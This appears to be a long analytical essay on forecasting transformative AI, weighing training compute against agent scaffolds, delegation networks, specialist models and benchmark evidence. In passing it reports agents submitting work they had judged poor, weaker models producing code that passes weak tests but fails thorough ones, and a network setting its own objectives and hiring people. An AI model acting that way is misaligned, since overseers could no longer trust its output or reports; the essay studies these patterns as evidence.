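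To form a network, agents must be able to find one another and exchange work in a common format. Companies have published protocols for this, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different developers pass each other tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as the agents' individual skills.

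How dense the network becomes depends on the cost of delegating. Suppose an agent could do a subtask itself at cost s, or pay a specialist c. Delegating adds a cost t for finding the specialist, explaining the job and checking the result. The agent should delegate when

c + t < s.

If a subtask would cost the agent $5 to do itself and the specialist charges $1, delegating is worthwhile only if the transaction cost, t, is below $4. If doing it itself would cost the agent $1.20, t has to be below 20 cents. As t falls, delegation becomes worthwhile for more subtasks. If these costs stay high, Tomašev and colleagues expect a sparse network and a delay in any general capability. If standards bring them close to zero, the network could become complex very quickly. They compare this with electricity and information technology, where firms had to reorganise before they saw large gains.

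A compute-based forecast has no term for t. All the models a patchwork needs might exist for years before delegation is cheap enough to connect them. The network might then become general when somebody releases a better coordinating program, without a new training run. Its arrival may have no clear date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects. In a weaker sense, they also count a network that sets its own objectives but hires people for narrow or physical jobs.

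Their evidence that individual models fall short is already dated. They cite time horizons below three hours on software tasks for most models, but leading agents now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. As single agents improve, a patchwork of models has less to add. Their economic argument holds up better. Most tasks don't justify the price of the most capable model, so buyers choose cheaper specialised ones. But this mainly concerns the cost of using models, which R₀ leaves out. It is a good reason to expect an economy with many models, but a much weaker reason to think developers could reach transformative AI with smaller training runs.

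### One model with conflicting tasks

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing mathematically that a system that routes each input to a specialist learns far more efficiently than one model trained on everything.

They begin with conflicts between tasks. Suppose there are K tasks, and task k has frequency αₖ and loss Lₖ(θ), where θ stands for the model's weights and a lower loss is better. A single model minimises the weighted total

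α₁L₁(θ) + … + α_K L_K(θ),

while each specialist minimises its own loss. If the tasks have different best weights, the single model has to settle somewhere between them.

A model with one weight illustrates this. Suppose task A is best done with the weight at 0 and task B with it at 1, the tasks are equally common, and the loss on each is half the squared distance from its best value. A single model settles at 0.5 and loses 0.125 on each task, while two specialists would lose nothing. If the loss on task A is multiplied by nine, the single model settles at 0.1 and loses 0.045 on task A and 0.405 on task B. Liao and colleagues call this the "Average Trap", and they expect the penalty to grow as the tasks become more diverse.

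The model in this example has to compromise because it has only one weight. If it used a + b × z instead, where z is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, setting a to 0 and b to 1 would give the best answer on both. A large network can do much the same if the task can be identified from the input. Liao and colleagues' router also relies on that information, so wherever routing is possible, a single network could in principle learn to separate the tasks internally.

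Their proof avoids this by assuming that each task has one best setting of the weights in its neighbourhood. Large networks typically have many equally good settings, and the good settings for different tasks can overlap. In their next argument, Liao and colleagues assume a network large enough to fit every training example exactly. If it can do that for all the tasks at once, fitting one task's training data doesn't require a worse fit to another's.

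They reply that the conclusion still holds for real networks as long as the tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions. Researchers do find such conflicts, which they call negative transfer, and have developed methods to reduce them. But a conflict during training doesn't prove that the finished model must be worse at each task. The trap is more convincing for a network too small to hold all the skills. It may then be a reason to train a bigger general model, and the extra compute this takes is a real disadvantage of generality.

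### How quickly the error falls

Liao and colleagues' main result concerns the amount of training data. Let D be the number of dimensions needed to describe every possible input, and d the much smaller number needed for one task. A learner needs roughly (1/ε)ᴰ examples to have one within a distance ε of every point in a D-dimensional space. N examples therefore leave gaps of about N^(−1/D), and Liao and colleagues assume that the single model's error shrinks at that rate.

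Each of the K specialists receives N/K examples but has to cover only d dimensions. Adding up their errors gives

K × (N/K)^(−1/d),

which shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). To halve its error when D is 20, the single model needs 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much data. A specialist with d equal to 4 needs only 16 times as much.

The table gives the errors for D = 20, d = 4, ten tasks and a trillion examples, with all constants set to one. The last column adds 2 to each dimension because the theorem that Liao and colleagues quote has an exponent of 1/(2 + D), although they later use 1/D.

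| Learner | Error using D and d | Error using D + 2 and d + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One model that ignores the structure of the data | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Ten specialists, errors added together | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| Ten specialists, average error | 0.0018 | 0.015 |
| One model that exploits the structure of the data | 0.0018 | 0.015 |

With the exponents that Liao and colleagues use, the specialists' combined error is a fourteenth of the single model's. The single model would need 10³⁵ examples to match it. With the other exponents, the specialists' advantage falls to a factor of about 2. But adding the ten errors together overstates the specialists' error, since each request goes to only one of them. Their average error is a tenth of the sum.

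The last row is a more serious problem for the argument. Liao and colleagues assume that real data lie on low-dimensional surfaces, one for each task. They let the specialists benefit from this but require the single model to learn the whole 20-dimensional space, including regions that contain no data.

A single learner doesn't have to do that. A very simple one could copy the answer from the nearest training example, or average the answers of several neighbours if the data are noisy. If a question and the relevant examples lie on the same four-dimensional surface, the distance to the nearest example shrinks as (N/K)^(−1/4), whatever D is. The learner doesn't need to know which surface the question is on, so it matches the specialists' average error without a router. How well large neural networks exploit such structure is an empirical question, but the theorem gives no reason to think they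 can't.

### What the theorem assumes about the specialists

The specialists' errors in the table also assume a perfect router. If the router sent 5% of requests to the wrong specialist, and each mistake raised the error on that request by 0.7, the overall error would rise by 0.035, about twice the specialists' combined error in the first column. Liao and colleagues estimate that the error rate of a neural-network router falls as √(K/M) with M training examples, so enough examples would make it small. But routing works best when each request clearly belongs to one task. A question such as "Why did this factory's costs rise?" might need an accountant, an engineer and somebody who knows the suppliers.

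They conclude that there is an ideal number of specialists, because too few would give up the gains from specialisation and too many would make routing difficult. Their formula doesn't quite show this, since with d fixed, both the specialists' combined error and the routing error grow with K. The conclusion would follow if dividing the tasks more finely also lowered d, which is plausible, but they don't include that in the formula.

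The proof also treats the tasks as having almost nothing in common. Liao and colleagues relax this in an appendix, where γ is the share of structure that all the tasks have in common. For a target error ε, the specialists' data requirement as a fraction of the single model's is then proportional to

K^d × ε^((1 − γ)(D − d)).

With the same dimensions, ten tasks and a target error of 0.1, the specialists need a trillionth as much data as a single model when the tasks share nothing, and a ten-thousandth as much when γ is 0.5. Both need the same amount when γ is 0.75, and the specialists need about 250 times more when it is 0.9. Liao and colleagues say that the specialists keep their advantage for any γ below 1, but this is guaranteed only as the target error approaches zero.

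In this version, overlap between tasks lowers the penalty for conflicts, but the single model still doesn't benefit from learning the shared part from all the tasks' data. Liao and colleagues say they assume abundant data, which is where that benefit matters least. As evidence that specialists need less data, they cite LoRA, which adapts a pre-trained language model by training a small number of extra weights, so those specialists start with everything a general model has already learned.

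A mixture-of-experts model is another way around the result, because one training run produces both its router and its experts. Liao and colleagues accept that such models use the same principle and take their success as support for the theory. They add that separate agents can use tools, work over many steps and combine in more varied ways. These may be real advantages, but the theorem's gain comes from routing, which a single model can do internally. Drexler describes a 2017 translation network in which a managing component chose among thousands of small experts for each fragment of a sentence. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. Drexler uses the network to show that broad systems divide their labour, but it also shows that this division can develop within one model.

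Liao and colleagues extend their result from a router to agents that pass work along a network. The error is then multiplied by a factor that measures how far each agent's mistakes spread. They show that the specialists keep their advantage as long as this factor is finite, but a finite factor could still be very large. They therefore recommend putting critics or votes after long chains of agents to stop mistakes from accumulating.

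### Shared training costs

The economic case for a general model starts with learning, which the theorem leaves out. Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) that training a model from scratch for every task would be extremely wasteful. Developers can instead train one foundation model, a large model with broad knowledge, and fine-tune it cheaply for each task.

Barnett imagines that a separate model for each task would cost $1 trillion. A hundred tasks would then cost $100 trillion, and companies would automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If instead $999 billion of the $1 trillion paid for general abilities that every task needs, and adapting the model cost another $1 billion per task, all hundred tasks would cost about $1.1 trillion. Companies could afford to automate almost nothing until the general model existed, and then nearly everything.

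Transfer reduces the training needed, because what a model learns for one task helps it with others. For example, writing contracts and writing code both require a model to follow instructions and keep track of a long document. Drexler's services can also share some learning, since one vision service can work for many clients. But this mostly reuses an existing skill, while a foundation model can also learn a new skill with less training.

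Barnett's example assumes that a specialist trained from scratch would cost as much as a general model, but some tasks are surely much easier. If a translation model cost $10 billion, someone could build it long before anyone could afford the general model. For all hundred tasks, though, separate training is cheaper only if the average specialist costs less than about $11 billion, roughly a ninetieth of Barnett's figure. Barnett also doubts that the change would come all at once. The gap between a model that can automate a few valuable tasks and one that can automate almost everything might be five to ten orders of magnitude of training compute, which is wider than Davidson's best guess of four.

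Barnett still expects many specialised models, because a general model costs more to run. A company might fine-tune a general model for translation and then compress it, but keep the model that acts as its chief executive as general as possible. Because specialised models made this way start from a general model, an economy full of them would be poor evidence that developers could have done without one.

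Commenters on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disputed at length whether millions of copies of GPT-4 would count as millions of AIs. One thought there were only a handful "in the sense that matters", since the copies shared their values and memories and a few large laboratories had trained all the leading models. Millions of fine-tuned versions owned by different companies, the commenter added, would come closer to what Drexler had forecast. The number of owners and versions hardly affects total training compute as long as the fine-tuning takes little compute.

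Drexler concedes much of this in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He says he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepts that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakens his argument that general systems would be more complicated to build. But he argues that "generality facilitates specialization", and points out that developers still adapt these models to particular tasks with fine-tuning and prompts, which makes them cheaper and more reliable.

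Separate training still makes sense when tasks have little in common. Drexler expects continued progress in protein design and robot control alongside language models, and a model trained mostly on text may not help much with either. The collection might therefore consist of one general model with many adapted versions, plus a few specialists trained on quite different data. The single-model assumption would then be wrong, but the estimate of R₀ would be nearly right if the general model accounted for most of the training compute.

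## The case that agents still depend on a capable base model

A scaffold can control what a model reads, when it runs and which of its answers to keep, but the model still has to produce the answers. Defenders of compute-based forecasts can therefore accept much of the case for agents and collections of specialised models, and still expect transformative AI to require some minimum amount of training compute, though perhaps less than a model working alone would need. If transformative research includes steps that no arrangement of today's models can do, somebody has to train a better model, and the cost of that training run limits how soon transformative AI can arrive.

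Noam Brown, a reasoning researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking time helps it. He compares a model below that level to a pigeon, which could think about chess for a thousand years without getting any better at it. He thinks the methods behind OpenAI's reasoning models would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2.

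### A hundred steps

A scaffold can make an agent much more reliable without changing the model's weights. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). With a perfect checker, one retry of each failed step raises this to about 78%, roughly 130 times the original rate, and unlimited retries would raise it to 100%.

Now suppose each step also has a 1% chance of being one the model can't do, however often it tries. A 100-step task contains no such step 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so retries can't raise the success rate above 37%. For a 300-step task, the ceiling is 5%. A better model that halved the share of impossible steps would raise the ceiling for 100 steps to 61%.

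A scaffold can sometimes get past a step the model can't do by dividing it into easier ones or finding another route. The agent is therefore limited by the steps it can't do, divide or avoid. The person who writes the scaffold may divide a step in a way the model wouldn't have thought of, but then that person has supplied part of the ability.

The assumption of a constant error rate is also too simple. Toby Ord proposed it for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they are only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord has since concluded that the error rate probably falls as a task goes on.

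*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish this, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern. For example, an agent that never errs on half its tasks and errs on 10% of steps in the other half gets 95% of steps right on average. It completes about 50% of 100-step tasks, whereas an agent with a 95% chance of success at every step would complete about 0.6%.

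Retries do little for an agent whose failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data on agents that attempted the same task several times. In 83% of cases, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. This suggests that many failures aren't bad luck, although an agent that fails a task several times in a row may still succeed on the fiftieth attempt.

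Zhao's own experiments showed a different problem. Two open reasoning models did worse on the same first steps when they had to do twice as many steps. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the effect. A scaffold that shows the model only what it needs for the current step could avoid much of this.

### Checkers that make mistakes

With a perfect checker and unlimited retries, a weak model does as well as a strong one on any step that both can sometimes do. A faulty checker makes the model's own ability matter again. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, T the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the highest accuracy that retries can reach as

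pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

The table applies this to each step of a 100-step task, with a checker that accepts every right answer.

| Model's success rate per step | 100 steps without checking | Unlimited retries, perfect checker | Unlimited retries, checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 100% | 59% |
| 80% | almost 0 | 100% | 8% |
| 50% | almost 0 | 100% | 0.007% |

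Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They let language models retry programming problems until their code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran much more thorough tests on that code. Weaker models more often produced code that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. For several of them, even unlimited retries could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

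Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for accepting wrong code. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if the attempts were free, because hard problems need more attempts and give wrong code more chances to pass the tests. However, much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. A formal proof checker doesn't accept wrong proofs, so a scaffold can get much more out of a weak model in mathematics than in work where nobody can write a reliable test. A month of scientific research probably includes a good deal of such work.

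Choosing the right answer is still difficult when a model generates more of them. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that models solved more problems at least once as the number of attempts rose, but common ways of picking the right answer did not keep up.

Checking each answer more times can even lower accuracy. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 40% of a model's answers are right. Most of the wrong answers pass a check 75% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many checks accepts 60%, because it reliably accepts every wrong answer that usually passes a single check. The highest achievable accuracy falls from 56% to 50%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that a model's repeated agreement with itself does not show that its judgments are sound.

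### Errors that copies share

The best counterexample to these arguments is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a scaffold that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and 20 disks take just over a million moves. The scaffold gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead, and it discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted.

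If a right answer with probability p competes with one wrong answer, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong and an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion, so all million moves are right about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues conclude that developers could scale AI up by dividing tasks into very small steps instead of continually improving the models.

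Their method works only if the right answer is likelier than any wrong one at every step. If 60% of calls give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, voting among copies makes the error more likely. The right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and only 1.7% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead. A reliable checker would solve this step, because the right answer turns up every two or three attempts.

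Copies of a model have the same weights, so they are likely to make some of the same errors. In the Hanoi experiment, before the scaffold discarded suspicious replies, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than they would have been if their errors were independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also put the strategy for solving the puzzle in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step, in order to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. Their result is good evidence that a weak model can execute a very long plan, but it doesn't show that the model could have worked out the plan itself.

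Specialised models don't necessarily share errors in this way, so the argument from impossible steps is weaker against them. If a second model could do nine in ten of the steps that the first could not, the share of impossible steps would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the maximum chance of completing a 100-step task would rise from 37% to 90%. But the system would need a way to tell which model to trust at each step. Each indispensable specialist would also still have its own training threshold, because it would need enough training to do its part.

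### How models absorb scaffolds

A second argument is that developers have repeatedly trained models to do things that scaffolds used to do for them, after which the scaffolds lost much of their advantage.

Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest case. Brown recalls that engineers built elaborate scaffolds that called GPT-4o many times to approximate reasoning. OpenAI then released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to Brown, people could give such a model the same question without a scaffold, and in many ways the scaffolds made the results worse. He expects current scaffolds to be "washed away by scale" too, and, with less confidence, the routers that choose between models.

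Tool use followed a similar course. In 2024, a lot of effort went into SWE-agent's special tools and interfaces for fixing software. A year later, the documentation for *mini swe agent*, from the same team, stated that much of this was no longer necessary. The new agent's core is about 100 lines of code, its only tool is a command line, and it scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

A new model can also quickly absorb work that the scaffold used to do. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled. Engineers added code that cleared the context and handed written notes to a fresh copy of the model. The problem had largely gone in Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, so Rajasekaran removed the code. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the context resets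 "dead weight" for the newer model. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also stopped dividing projects into short "sprints" that each covered one feature.

In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), Han-Chung Lee expects almost all scaffold code to "dissolve into the next generation of models". Guo and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the weights, but they expect some of this work to stay outside the weights.

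At first, training a model to reason step by step took little extra training beyond pre-training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1. Leading developers often spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training a model.

But a model can't always absorb what its scaffold does. The small model that Gai and colleagues trained on competition mathematics never matched its scaffold, and the same happened on two simpler tasks, bracket matching and a box-pushing puzzle. More data and longer training made little difference, but a bigger model narrowed or closed the gap. At least on familiar kinds of problems, a model of the same size could match a very simple scaffold that deleted the last few symbols and tried again.

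*Training with Harnesses* (2026) reports that its models absorbed their scaffolds more fully. After learning from runs with a scaffold, they did as well or better without it. On a legal benchmark, putting the scaffold back interfered with the model's reasoning, because the scaffold retrieved similar cases that often suggested an obvious but wrong charge. These scaffolds mostly had the model plan before solving or draft before checking, so they were probably simple enough to fit into one stretch of reasoning. A scaffold that runs a large search would be harder to absorb.

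Absorption strengthens the case for forecasting a single model, but scaffolds can still change the forecast. In the inequality R₀ ≤ S × H × G × E, absorption moves a gain from E, the scaffold's contribution, to G, the efficiency of training. A forecaster should count that gain only once, in whichever term currently includes it. If a scaffold makes a 2031 model sufficient, transformative AI can arrive that year, even if the 2032 model no longer needs the scaffold.

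Developers also keep building new scaffolds for harder work. Rajasekaran asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. Working alone, it produced a program whose games didn't respond to the player's input. With a planner and a separate evaluator, at more than 20 times the cost, it produced one whose games did. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for many jobs but still helped with those at the edge of the model's ability. The first transformative AI will presumably be working near the edge of what its models can do, where a scaffold would be worth most.

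### The strong and weak versions

The strong version of this reply is that scaffolds add almost nothing to a capable model. If so, the requirement with the best scaffold, R₀(h), would be practically the same as R₀, and a forecaster could ignore scaffolds. Lee predicts something close to this for the future, but the strong version describes the present poorly. The video game example counts against it, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance in their data than models do.

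A weaker version of the argument is that scaffolds multiply the base model's ability. This is almost literally true of repeated attempts. If an attempt rarely succeeds, k attempts with a perfect checker succeed about k times as often. Twenty attempts raise a success rate of 0.1% to about 2%, but they are of no practical use if the rate is one in a billion.

Brown appears to hold something like the weak version. In poker and other games, he found that thinking before acting helped as much as making the model a thousand to a hundred thousand times bigger, but he still thinks a model has to reach a certain level before it can benefit.

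A compute threshold requires only the weak version of this claim. If the best scaffold improves a model as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute would at the relevant scale, a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP falls to 3 × 10³² FLOP. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would still be far too weak, since its scaffold would have to match a three-billion-fold increase. As long as the gain from scaffolding is finite, some amount of training compute is too little, and forecasters can ask when developers will be able to afford more.

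A forecaster who accepts this defence concedes that the requirement for an unaided model needs correcting, and has to estimate the gain from scaffolding to do so. That gain may vary between models, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the same scaffold can help one model and hinder another. The threshold may also be gradual. If a weaker model succeeds a tenth as often, ten times as many attempts can make up for it when there is a good checker, so the minimum training run depends partly on how much computation people will pay for after training.

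The distinction between model and scaffold may become less useful. *Language Models will be Scaffolds* argues that a language model is anything that turns text into text, so a neural network wrapped in code that lets it call itself can count as one. This would change what people mean by "one model", but the neural network inside would still be the part that takes compute to train.

### What would count against the reply

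The weak version would be hard to defend if a fixed older model overtook a much newer one through its scaffold alone. A small lead on one benchmark isn't enough. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 at coding, but the scaffold only had to make up for a tenfold difference in training compute, which is well within the gains the weak version allows. A serious counterexample would be a 2024 model whose scaffold let it outperform the best 2026 models running in a plain loop on a wide range of long tasks. The scaffold would have to do this without calling newer models or containing solutions they had written. If the older model's lead kept growing as people improved its scaffold, there would be little reason to think its training compute set any important limit.

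The reply would also fail if an agent's tools, rather than its base model, supplied the most difficult abilities. A pigeon trained to peck at whichever move a chess program displays would beat any grandmaster without understanding chess. If transformative research came to depend on conventional software in this way, the base model might need only enough ability to operate it. If the tool were itself a trained model, its training compute would count towards the total, as it would for any other specialised model. And if the base model had written the tool, the ability would still have come from the base model. A forecaster could test for this by keeping an agent's tools the same and swapping its base model for a much weaker one. If the results hardly changed, the agent's performance would depend mostly on its tools.

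## Evidence on how much the model and the scaffold each contribute

Researchers can compare the two contributions by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Each score then breaks down into

score of model m in scaffold s = overall average + aₘ + bₛ + cₘₛ + noise.

Here aₘ is the model's mean score over all the scaffolds minus the overall average, and bₛ is the scaffold's mean score over all the models minus the overall average. The term cₘₛ is what the particular pairing adds or subtracts. It is large when a model does unusually well in a scaffold that suits few other models.

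If the a terms dominate, training compute is a reasonable guide to what agents can do. If the b terms are large, good scaffolds help every model, which is the assumption behind using a single factor E(Y). If the c terms are large, how much a scaffold adds depends on the model inside it.

Published studies disagree about how much the model and the scaffold each contribute. In some, switching models changes the score several times as much as switching scaffolds. In others, the same model scores 20 or even 40 points higher in one scaffold than in another.

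### Company scaffolds and simple loops

METR measures most time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again in a loop. Before each action, Triframe makes extra calls to the model to get strategic advice, propose actions and rate the proposals, then carries out the highest-rated one. AI companies have put far more work into their own coding products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so some readers suspected that METR was underestimating the models.

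In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons with earlier results from ReAct and Triframe. It then resampled the data many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

Transcripts suggest why the company products did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and check the work along the way, whereas the agent works alone on METR's tasks. Claude Code could therefore be much more useful to a programmer than it was in this test.

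METR lists several other limitations of its test. The company scaffolds might need more tokens, although quadrupling the budget for Opus in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 does, but METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. The software connecting the products to the tests was also rough, and small changes to the prompts might have moderately improved the results. METR concludes only that the scaffold does not make a huge difference for these models. A test like this could miss a gain of 50%, which would still matter to a forecaster who extrapolates time horizons.

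The SWE-bench Verified results that Guo and colleagues collected go back further, but they are not strong evidence that scaffolds matter less as models improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores span 20 points, from 33.6% to 53.6%, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 span about four, from 73.2% to 77.6%. The first spread is wide because of a single score, the 33.6% from a June 2024 version of SWE-agent. The other five scaffolds tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored between 49.0% and 53.6%. The second spread mixes two models, with the 73.2% from Opus 4 and the 77.6% from Opus 4.5.

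Tracking one scaffold across several models gives a better comparison. Mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, performed nearly as well as the best public scaffold by the time of Opus 4.5.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Best other public scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | Fewer failures with Anthropic's scaffold than with mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 23% |
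| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 72.7% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 18% |

The gap between the simple scaffold and Anthropic's own fell from 10.9 points to 4.1, but a model that already solves three quarters of the issues leaves fewer failures for a scaffold to fix. As a share of the remaining failures, the benefit of Anthropic's scaffold hardly changed. Guo and colleagues warn that the sources used different reasoning settings and numbers of attempts, which makes small differences in the table unreliable. The effect of better models is much clearer, because the score with mini-SWE-agent rose 24 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5.

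### Studies in which the model mattered more

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports the most lopsided split between model and scaffold. In more than 25,000 runs, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each in two scaffolds, on tasks from eight scientific domains. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. According to the abstract, the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

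The 41.4% is narrower than the abstract suggests. The researchers wrote separate sets of questions to test the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain calls for. They gave these questions to the models and estimated each model's ability with a standard formula from educational testing,

P(model j answers question i correctly) = σ( aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ) ),

where σ converts any number into a probability. A question's difficulty is bᵢ, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and θⱼ is the model's ability. They then predicted success on the actual tasks from these abilities and from the domain, the breadth of the task, the scaffold and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions. The reasoning-ability term accounts for 41.4% of the variance that this prediction explains. The combination of domain and breadth accounts for 30.1%.

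So the 41.4% reflects how well a test of reasoning predicts success as an agent. The researchers estimated reasoning ability separately for each model in each domain, so some of that share may come from differences between domains. But knowledge is also a property of the base model and has its own term, so including that term would raise the model's total.

The 1.5% figure calls for even more caution, because the two scaffolds were so similar. One was ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as one stream of text. In the other, the model made its requests in its provider's structured format. The rest of the system was the same, and neither scaffold added a planner or a checker. Both gave the model the same tools, which the researchers counted as part of the environment. The experiment therefore shows that the format of a tool request matters little, not that scaffolds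 in general matter little. The models differed much more, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released more than a year apart.

In a stronger intervention, the researchers started some runs with the first steps of an earlier successful run already done. When the task was to build a machine-learning pipeline, one or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate above normal. For identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning chemical syntheses, the head start helped only when it left one or two steps to go. This is better evidence that agents depend on their base models, because the agents failed even with help that few scaffolds could provide. Other kinds of help might still work, such as a program that checks each conclusion against the evidence. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs that the researchers analysed for reasoning, all of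 which used ReAct.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, compared scaffolds that differ more. They took applications made of many small services that communicate over a network, and deliberately slowed them down by, for example, making one service send many small requests instead of a few large ones. An agent had to restore the speed without breaking anything. If L_D is the average delay in the slowed version, L_R the delay in the clean version and L_O the delay after the agent's changes, the score is

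100 × (L_D − L_O) / (L_D − L_R),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100.

The researchers ran three models in three scaffolds on 65 problems, three times each, for a total of 1,755 runs.

| Scaffold | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 42.0 | 39.2 | 29.8 |
| OpenCode | 40.2 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| Claude Code | 38.3 | 39.4 | 23.4 |

Averaged over the scaffolds, GLM and Qwen beat DeepSeek by 12.7 and 9.3 points, and both differences were statistically significant. The largest average difference between scaffolds was 3.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. GLM's 3.4-point lead over Qwen was not significant either.

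Adding one tool raised the score more than any change of scaffold did. In nearly half of the runs that scored zero, the agent had written working code that sped nothing up, usually because it had misjudged which part of the system was slow. One agent looked at the lock that was causing a 141-fold slowdown and left it alone because the operations inside it seemed fast. The researchers then gave Qwen in Claude Code a tool for measuring how long each part of the system took, and its average score rose 8.3 points, from 39.4 to 47.7, above all nine of the original combinations. That gain is more than twice GLM's lead over Qwen, but the researchers ran this version only once, and it did worse than before on two of the seven applications.

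Scaffolds with similar scores can also differ greatly in how many tokens (words or word fragments) they use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the scaffolds' success rates differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had typical failures that were the same with both models. For example, one tended to run out of time in idle loops. In a forecast of training compute, these scaffolds would count as nearly equivalent, yet a company with a fixed number of chips might get 40 times as much work from one as from another.

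### Studies with large gaps between scaffolds

Guo and colleagues found much larger gaps on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks also use a command line. The public leaderboard had 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points, and 14 of the models had gaps of at least 10 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a scaffold from a project that automatically searches for better designs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored lowest in its maker's own command-line product, with 59.4%, compared with 80.2% in its best scaffold.

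Anyone can enter the leaderboard, and entrants have a strong incentive to tune their scaffolds to it. They may also use different prompts and budgets. These gaps therefore show how much a determined developer can gain on a known set of tasks, which is probably more than the same scaffold would add on other tasks.

On WebArena, a test of using websites, GPT-4o scored 19.2% in one scaffold and 54.6% in another. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, scored 51.2% in a general-purpose scaffold and 71.6% in a more specialised one. GPT-4o's best score was therefore slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's score in the general-purpose scaffold, but Gemini 3 Pro led by 17 percentage points when the scaffolds were comparable. If older models in better scaffolds outperformed newer models across a wide range of long tasks, that would threaten the claim that agents depend on their base models.

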